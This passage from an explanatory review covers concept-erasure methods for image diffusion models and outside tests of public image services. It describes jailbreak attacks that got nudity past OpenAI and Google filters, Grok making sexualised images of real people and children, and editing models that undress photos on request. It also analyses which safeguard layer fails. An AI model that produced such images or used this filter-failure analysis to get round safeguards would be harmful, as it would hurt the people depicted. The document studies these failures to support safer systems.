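Many of these methods assume a U-Net with separate cross-attention layers. *Z-Erase* (Jiang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) studied Z-Image, a transformer that merges text and image more fully than FLUX and uses the same query, key and value matrices for both. Fine-tuning those matrices to suppress a concept also changed how the model processes the picture, and the model produced noise.

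Their remedy is to give the text vectors a small correction of their own:

$$H'_{\text{image}}=H_{\text{image}}W,\qquad H'_{\text{text}}=H_{\text{text}}(W+\Delta W)$$

$H$ holds the vectors that enter a layer, $W$ is the shared matrix, which stays fixed, and $\Delta W$ is the correction that training adjusts. Z-Erase trains $\Delta W$ with a version of ESD's loss and also reduces attention to the concept's tokens. If an update would disturb unrelated concepts by more than a set tolerance, which Z-Erase checks at each step, it changes the update's direction to preserve them better.

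With this separation in place, older methods could run on Z-Image, though not well. In Jiang and colleagues' examples, an adapted UCE edit severely distorted the picture, and two other methods left nudity in it. Z-Erase did better on the same examples, but it leaves the processing of the image vectors unchanged and can affect the picture only through the text. The experiments on U-Nets give some reason to expect that visual knowledge would survive such an edit.

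GEM, by Grebe and colleagues, works on FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3.5. It builds on a simple form of training in which a frozen copy of the original model acts as a teacher:

$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}\,\big\lVert v_\theta(x_t\mid c)-v_{\theta_0}(x_t\mid \hat c)\big\rVert_2^2$$

Here $v$ is the estimated direction of travel for the noisy latent $x_t$, $c$ is the unsafe prompt, and $\hat c$ is a safe alternative. The model learns to respond to the unsafe prompt as its teacher responds to the safe one. ESD instead pushes the model away from the unsafe prompt. GEM combines both approaches in a single target and applies it at the stages of generation that most affect the result.

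GEM doesn't need cross-attention layers because it targets the model's output rather than a particular matrix. Grebe and colleagues report that it trains more than four times as fast as EraseFlow, the previous leading method for FLUX. GEM still depends on the developer's choice of unsafe prompts and safe alternatives, so it remains unclear which other inputs it covers.

### What the edits damage

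Researchers usually check for side effects with COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with captions. They use the edited model to generate pictures from the captions, then compute two scores. FID measures the distance between two sets of pictures, so lower is better. The CLIP score measures how well a picture matches its prompt.

This table shows some of Farashah and colleagues' results on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The second column is the average NudeNet success rate for the three fixed sets of adversarial prompts. FID here appears to measure distance from the original model's pictures.

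| Model | Attack success | FID | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 92.6% | – | 31.45 |
| UCE | 43.4% | 11.75 | 31.28 |
| ESD | 32.6% | 11.96 | 30.55 |
| SalUn | 4.0% | 36.44 | 28.80 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 14.37 | 29.17 |
| DES | 1.2% | 14.08 | 30.48 |
| TEA | 1.1% | 13.96 | 30.72 |

Methods that suppress nudity more strongly generally change ordinary pictures more. In the full comparison, every method with a lower FID than TEA had an average attack success rate above 30%. But the pattern isn't strict, since SalUn damages ordinary pictures far more than TEA and suppresses slightly less nudity.

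The trade-off also appears within a single method. When Farashah and colleagues quadrupled the weight on preserving harmless prompts, TEA's CLIP score rose from 30.34 to 30.97, but the average attack success rate also rose, from 1.25% to 4.96%.

FID values are comparable only within one test. For the same edit, TEA's FID was 13.96 on 5,000 pictures and 46.50 on 1,000. In Gong and colleagues' much larger COCO test, UCE scored 1.82 and RECE 2.82, so RECE's extra rounds of erasure changed ordinary pictures somewhat more.

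FID and CLIP can both miss errors of composition, such as a missing object or a colour on the wrong thing, because FID compares whole sets of pictures and CLIP is largely insensitive to the relations between words. *The Illusion of High Utility in Safety Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) therefore also used TIFA, in which a model answers questions about each picture to check whether it contains what the prompt requested. DES scored 71.6, lower than the unedited model. The paper's own method scored 75.4.

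The paper attributes the loss to changes in how embeddings lie relative to one another. DES preserved these relations better than AdvUnlearn, but less well than the new method. The evidence is a correlation across a few methods, so it doesn't establish the cause. In Ahn and Jung's example pictures, competing methods make the same kind of error. AdvUnlearn left out a bathroom specified in the prompt, and SalUn left out a checkered floor.

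Erasing a concept is more likely to damage those close to it. The clearest evidence comes from tests on celebrities. After TEA erased one celebrity from Stable Diffusion 1.4, a face classifier still recognised 89.7% of pictures of 100 others, almost the same as before the edit. After it erased ten, the figure fell to 82.6%. Grebe and colleagues report that, in one setting on FLUX, only 16.7% of the celebrities that should have remained were still recognisable after EraseFlow, compared with 74.7% after GEM.

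An edited model can also pass a test by drawing less. When Farashah and colleagues used ESD to erase celebrities, between 26% and 34% of the pictures that should have shown one contained no detectable face. A model that had stopped drawing people would likewise get a perfect score on a test that uses a nudity detector.

Concepts close to nudity include swimwear, classical sculpture and medical illustration. DES deliberately protects such prompts less, because its training holds safe embeddings in place less firmly when they are close to "nudity". That is a reasonable choice for a developer who puts safety first, but tests using everyday captions would barely show the resulting damage.

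### Training the concept back in

All the attacks in these tests change the model's inputs. Someone who has the weights can also change the model itself by training it further. Farashah and colleagues exclude such training from their tests and leave resistance to it for future work, so TEA's low success rates don't measure that resistance.

*Unstable Unlearning* found that an erased concept, cars, returned this way. But it tested MACE, an older method, so the result may not apply to VisualErase or the encoder edits.

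Fine-tuning can also teach nudity to a model that never had it, so testing whether fine-tuning restores suppressed nudity would require a control model trained without the concept, as the learned-vector probe does.

Whether a model recovers the concept or learns it anew matters less to someone deciding whether to publish it. An edit that takes seconds or minutes makes nudity harder to get from the released model, but it does not control what other people later train the model to do. A company that hosts the model and keeps the weights private can prevent such changes by not offering fine-tuning, or it can recheck the model after each customer's training.

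## What tests of public image services show

When a company keeps its image model's weights private, outsiders cannot run most of the tests that researchers apply to open models. For example, they cannot learn a new input vector for a model they reach only through a website. They can only send requests and examine the results. Several groups did this in 2026 and got nudity from services with very different protections. OpenAI and Google run filters around their generators, and testers attacked those filters. The company behind the chatbot Grok permitted much that OpenAI and Google forbid. Many image-editing tools on the model-sharing site Hugging Face had no filter.

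### Guarded services under attack

OpenAI's safety documentation for ChatGPT Images 2.5 describes safeguards on both the text of a request and the picture. It also acknowledges that the model's greater realism could, without safeguards, allow more convincing sexual deepfakes. White Circle, the AI security company behind the study by Kharlapenko and colleagues, measured how often an automated attack gets through protections of this kind. It published the study in September 2026, then tested newer models that Google and OpenAI had released in the meantime. EURweb reports these success rates for nudity:

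| Developer | Model in the original study | Success rate | Newer model | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2 | 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1 | 20.7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2 | 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare | 7.8% |

The original study also tested DALL·E 3, an older OpenAI model, and the attack succeeded 13.3% of the time. It succeeded only a quarter as often against GPT-Image-2. Some news coverage reported the DALL·E 3 figure imprecisely. Infobae's *Un método de ataque logró que ChatGPT generara desnudos* (2026) gives 13% in its headline as the rate for ChatGPT, and Watson's *Forscher knacken Nacktbild-Sperren von OpenAI und Google* gives it as the result for the tested models in general.

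An attack counts as a success if at least one of its three pictures is bad, so the share of bad pictures is probably lower than the success rate. For Nano Banana 2, that share must be between 3.2%, if each successful attack produced only one bad picture, and 9.5%, if each produced three.

Under White Circle's scoring, which was calibrated against human labels, an earlier attack almost never succeeded. Even these seemingly low rates are therefore better evidence that a determined attacker can get nudity from these services. However, White Circle designed both the new attack and the scoring, so the scoring may favour its own method.

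The company also has a commercial interest in the subject, which is a reason to want another group to repeat the test. According to Infobae, its founder, Denis Shilov, argues that governments should require independent evaluations, and a security company could profit from such a rule. OpenAI did not respond to a request for comment from the news site Ars Technica.

The success rate more than doubled for both companies' newer models. White Circle suggests that more capable models may be better at following unusual instructions, or that developers may have prioritized new abilities over safeguards. Watson notes that neither explanation has any proof so far. A third possibility is that the scoring makes more mistakes on the new models' pictures, since its precision varied between systems in the original study.

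Two pairs of models are too few to show that image services in general are getting worse. GPT-Image-2.5-Flare did worse than GPT-Image-2 but better than DALL·E 3. OpenAI based the protections for ChatGPT Images 2.0 on those of version 1.5 and added others for new risks, but these additions don't show that a particular attack will succeed less often, because its success rate depends on how well the protections work together against it.

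*A Safety Report* reports a 52% safe rate for Google's Nano Banana Pro on T2ISafety, a benchmark that covers image safety in general. The other 48% is therefore not a nudity rate and can't be compared with White Circle's figures.

### Grok and its changing rules

People can use Grok inside the social network X or as a separate service. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes how, in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could have Grok alter photographs of real people with simple text requests. Some users had it alter photographs of children to make them appear undressed.

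The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok made about 23,000 sexualised pictures of children between 29 December and 8 January. It found 101 in a random sample of 20,000 pictures that Grok had made in that period, and scaled up from there. Vergnolle writes that Grok produced "at least" 23,000 child sexual abuse images, which is misleading because the number is an extrapolation, and sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

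The group classified about 65% of the whole sample as sexualised. Its definition included people in underwear or swimwear, so the share of nude pictures must have been lower, though the sample doesn't show by how much.

In January 2026, Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X. Ofcom could not investigate the creation of illegal images in the separate Grok service because the law only partly covers chatbots. SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), which runs Grok, still blocked people from using that service to make or view pictures of real people in revealing clothes such as bikinis.

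*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) reports that, in other tests, Reuters found Grok continued to make sexualised pictures of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. A filter that reads the text would have had enough information to block those requests, so a subtle mismatch between the filter and the image model is an unlikely explanation. More plausibly, no filter checked for lack of consent, or the filter's rules allowed such requests.

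In July 2026, Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* reported that the security firm Mindgard had obtained pictures of nude women from Grok with a prompt that contained no explicit request for sexual content. Grok may have permitted some adult nudity at the time, so the pictures may not show that a safeguard failed.

Its rules for the UK later became stricter. In an October update, Ofcom said that SpaceXAI had restricted people with UK IP addresses from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content with the separate service's image generator. This restriction is almost certainly part of the software around the model, because the model's weights don't change with the user's location. The model can presumably still generate the content that is now restricted in the UK.

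Vergnolle blames SpaceXAI's choices. She writes that Grok's guardrails "were removed, or never built" for the sake of speed, edginess and market value. She cites press reports that its safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025, and a legal complaint alleging that the company failed to use standard safeguards. She also found that none of X's three annual risk reports, which EU law requires, assessed Grok as a risk.

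Some of this is still only alleged. As of October, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law, and the European Commission's investigation was still open in early December. But permissive rules and a small safety team would explain most of what users got from Grok without reference to prompt embeddings.

### Editing models that simply comply

In *Unmoderated by Design*, a report for the European nonprofit AI Forensics, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) examined Hugging Face's Spaces, which are web pages where anyone can run a model without installing it. They identified the models behind the top-ranked Spaces for image editing in June 2026, gave each model an AI-generated picture of a woman and asked it directly to undress her. Seven of the top nine models complied.

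The testers tried a single request on nine models, without disguising it or searching for wording that would work. The test shows that undressing a person in a picture is an ordinary capability of widely used editing models, but it is too small to show how reliably they comply.

The Spaces themselves added little protection. Bouchaud and Semenzin used a language model to review the source code of popular Spaces that produce pictures or video. Only 3% contained a check on the output, and none checked the prompt or the uploaded picture. The few with a check typically used the image checker that came with Stable Diffusion. This review would miss a safeguard inside the model or on a remote server, but the seven models that complied evidently had no effective safeguard.

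To find out what people ask for, the researchers set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. They collected 1,081 different submissions in a week. A vision-language model classified 73% of them as sexual, and the researchers checked a subset of its labels. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise the person in the picture, and 6.7% targeted a minor.

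The 73% isn't necessarily a lower bound, though Bouchaud and Semenzin call it one because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual content. To protect users' privacy, they recorded no accounts or addresses, so they can't tell how many people sent the requests, and someone who got an error message may have tried again with different wording. People whom commercial services had refused may also have been more likely to use Spaces like these. The figure describes requests to a few Spaces in one week, which is enough to show that the demand exists.

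Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content without the subject's explicit consent. IBTimes UK's *One Prompt Was Enough to 'Undress' Women and Children* reports that, in practice, each developer decides whether to add safeguards. In August, AI Forensics built a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such pictures, and argued that running such tests across the whole site would substantially reduce the risk.

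Since 2 December 2026, the EU has banned AI systems that are designed to make non-consensual intimate pictures or that lack reasonable safeguards against making them.

The seven models produced nudity because the prompt explicitly asked for it, they had learned to draw it, and nothing stopped the image from reaching the user. Embeddings aren't needed to explain this. A basic prompt filter could have caught this request, though it might miss subtler wording.

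### Which layer failed

A nude picture from a guarded service proves that the generator can draw nudity and that every layer let this picture through. It doesn't show which layer should have stopped it. In this invented example, three services have the same attack success rate for different reasons:

| Service | Attacks that pass the prompt filter | Of those, attacks that produce a nude picture | Of those, pictures that the checker misses | Success rate |
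|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 20% | 50% | 9.5% |
| B | 20% | 95% | 50% | 9.5% |
| C | 50% | 95% | 20% | 9.5% |

Service A has a very weak prompt filter, but its generator rarely produces nudity. The generators in B and C produce it nearly every time, so those services rely on their filters to block it. An outsider who sees only the final images would measure a nudity rate of 9.5% for all three.

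The example also shows why White Circle's follow-up is hard to interpret. If a new model follows unusual instructions better, the second percentage for service A could double from 20% to 40%, which would raise its success rate to 19% with no change to the filters. For B and C, that percentage is already 95%, so a similar rise in the success rate would have to come from weaker filters or a better attack. Readers can't tell from White Circle's figures which case applies.

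### How often ordinary users meet nudity

An attack success rate doesn't measure the risk to ordinary users, because attackers look for requests that get past the safeguards. Suppose one in 10,000 requests to a service resembled White Circle's attacks. At a success rate of 9.5%, about one request in 100,000 would be a successful attack. The real proportion could be far higher or lower, and this estimate excludes any nudity from innocent requests.

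To measure the risk to ordinary users, researchers would need a random sample of a service's requests and the pictures they produced. The Grok sample comes closest because it consisted of pictures that people had made. But it comes from eleven days in which many users were deliberately asking for sexualised pictures, so it doesn't show how often someone gets one by accident. AI Forensics collected requests without producing any pictures, so its data don't show what people would have received.

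### Whether embeddings were the cause

Mindgard, a company that attacks AI models so that their developers can fix the weaknesses, found that a prompt that did not specify any subject led ChatGPT to produce gory and sexualised pictures, some of which showed nudity. The BBC reported this earlier finding in June 2026, and MyJoyOnline carried the report as *ChatGPT can be made to generate sexualised and violent images, researchers find*. An explanation based on embeddings seems plausible at first, because some open models also draw nude figures from innocent text.

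In ChatGPT, however, the language model may have added the sexual subject to the description it passed to the image generator. If so, the generator produced the image from an explicit request, and the vectors for the user's own words didn't directly affect the result. The BBC's account doesn't include the text that the generator received, so it doesn't show whether this happened.

OpenAI responded by adding safeguards against this type of prompt, although Mindgard said it could still get concerning pictures. Changes like this make outside tests hard to repeat, because later testers may not be using the same version of the service.

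White Circle's successful attacks also have several possible causes. The wording may have produced vectors that the filter misclassified, the language model may have rewritten the request, or the image checker may have failed to flag a picture that the generator produced as instructed. OpenAI and Google could look for the cause by comparing their records of the filter's score, the text that reached the generator and the checker's score for each successful attack. To test the embedding explanation directly, they would have to replace the vectors of individual words, as researchers have done with FLUX and Stable Diffusion, while keeping that text and the seed fixed, and see whether the nudity disappears.
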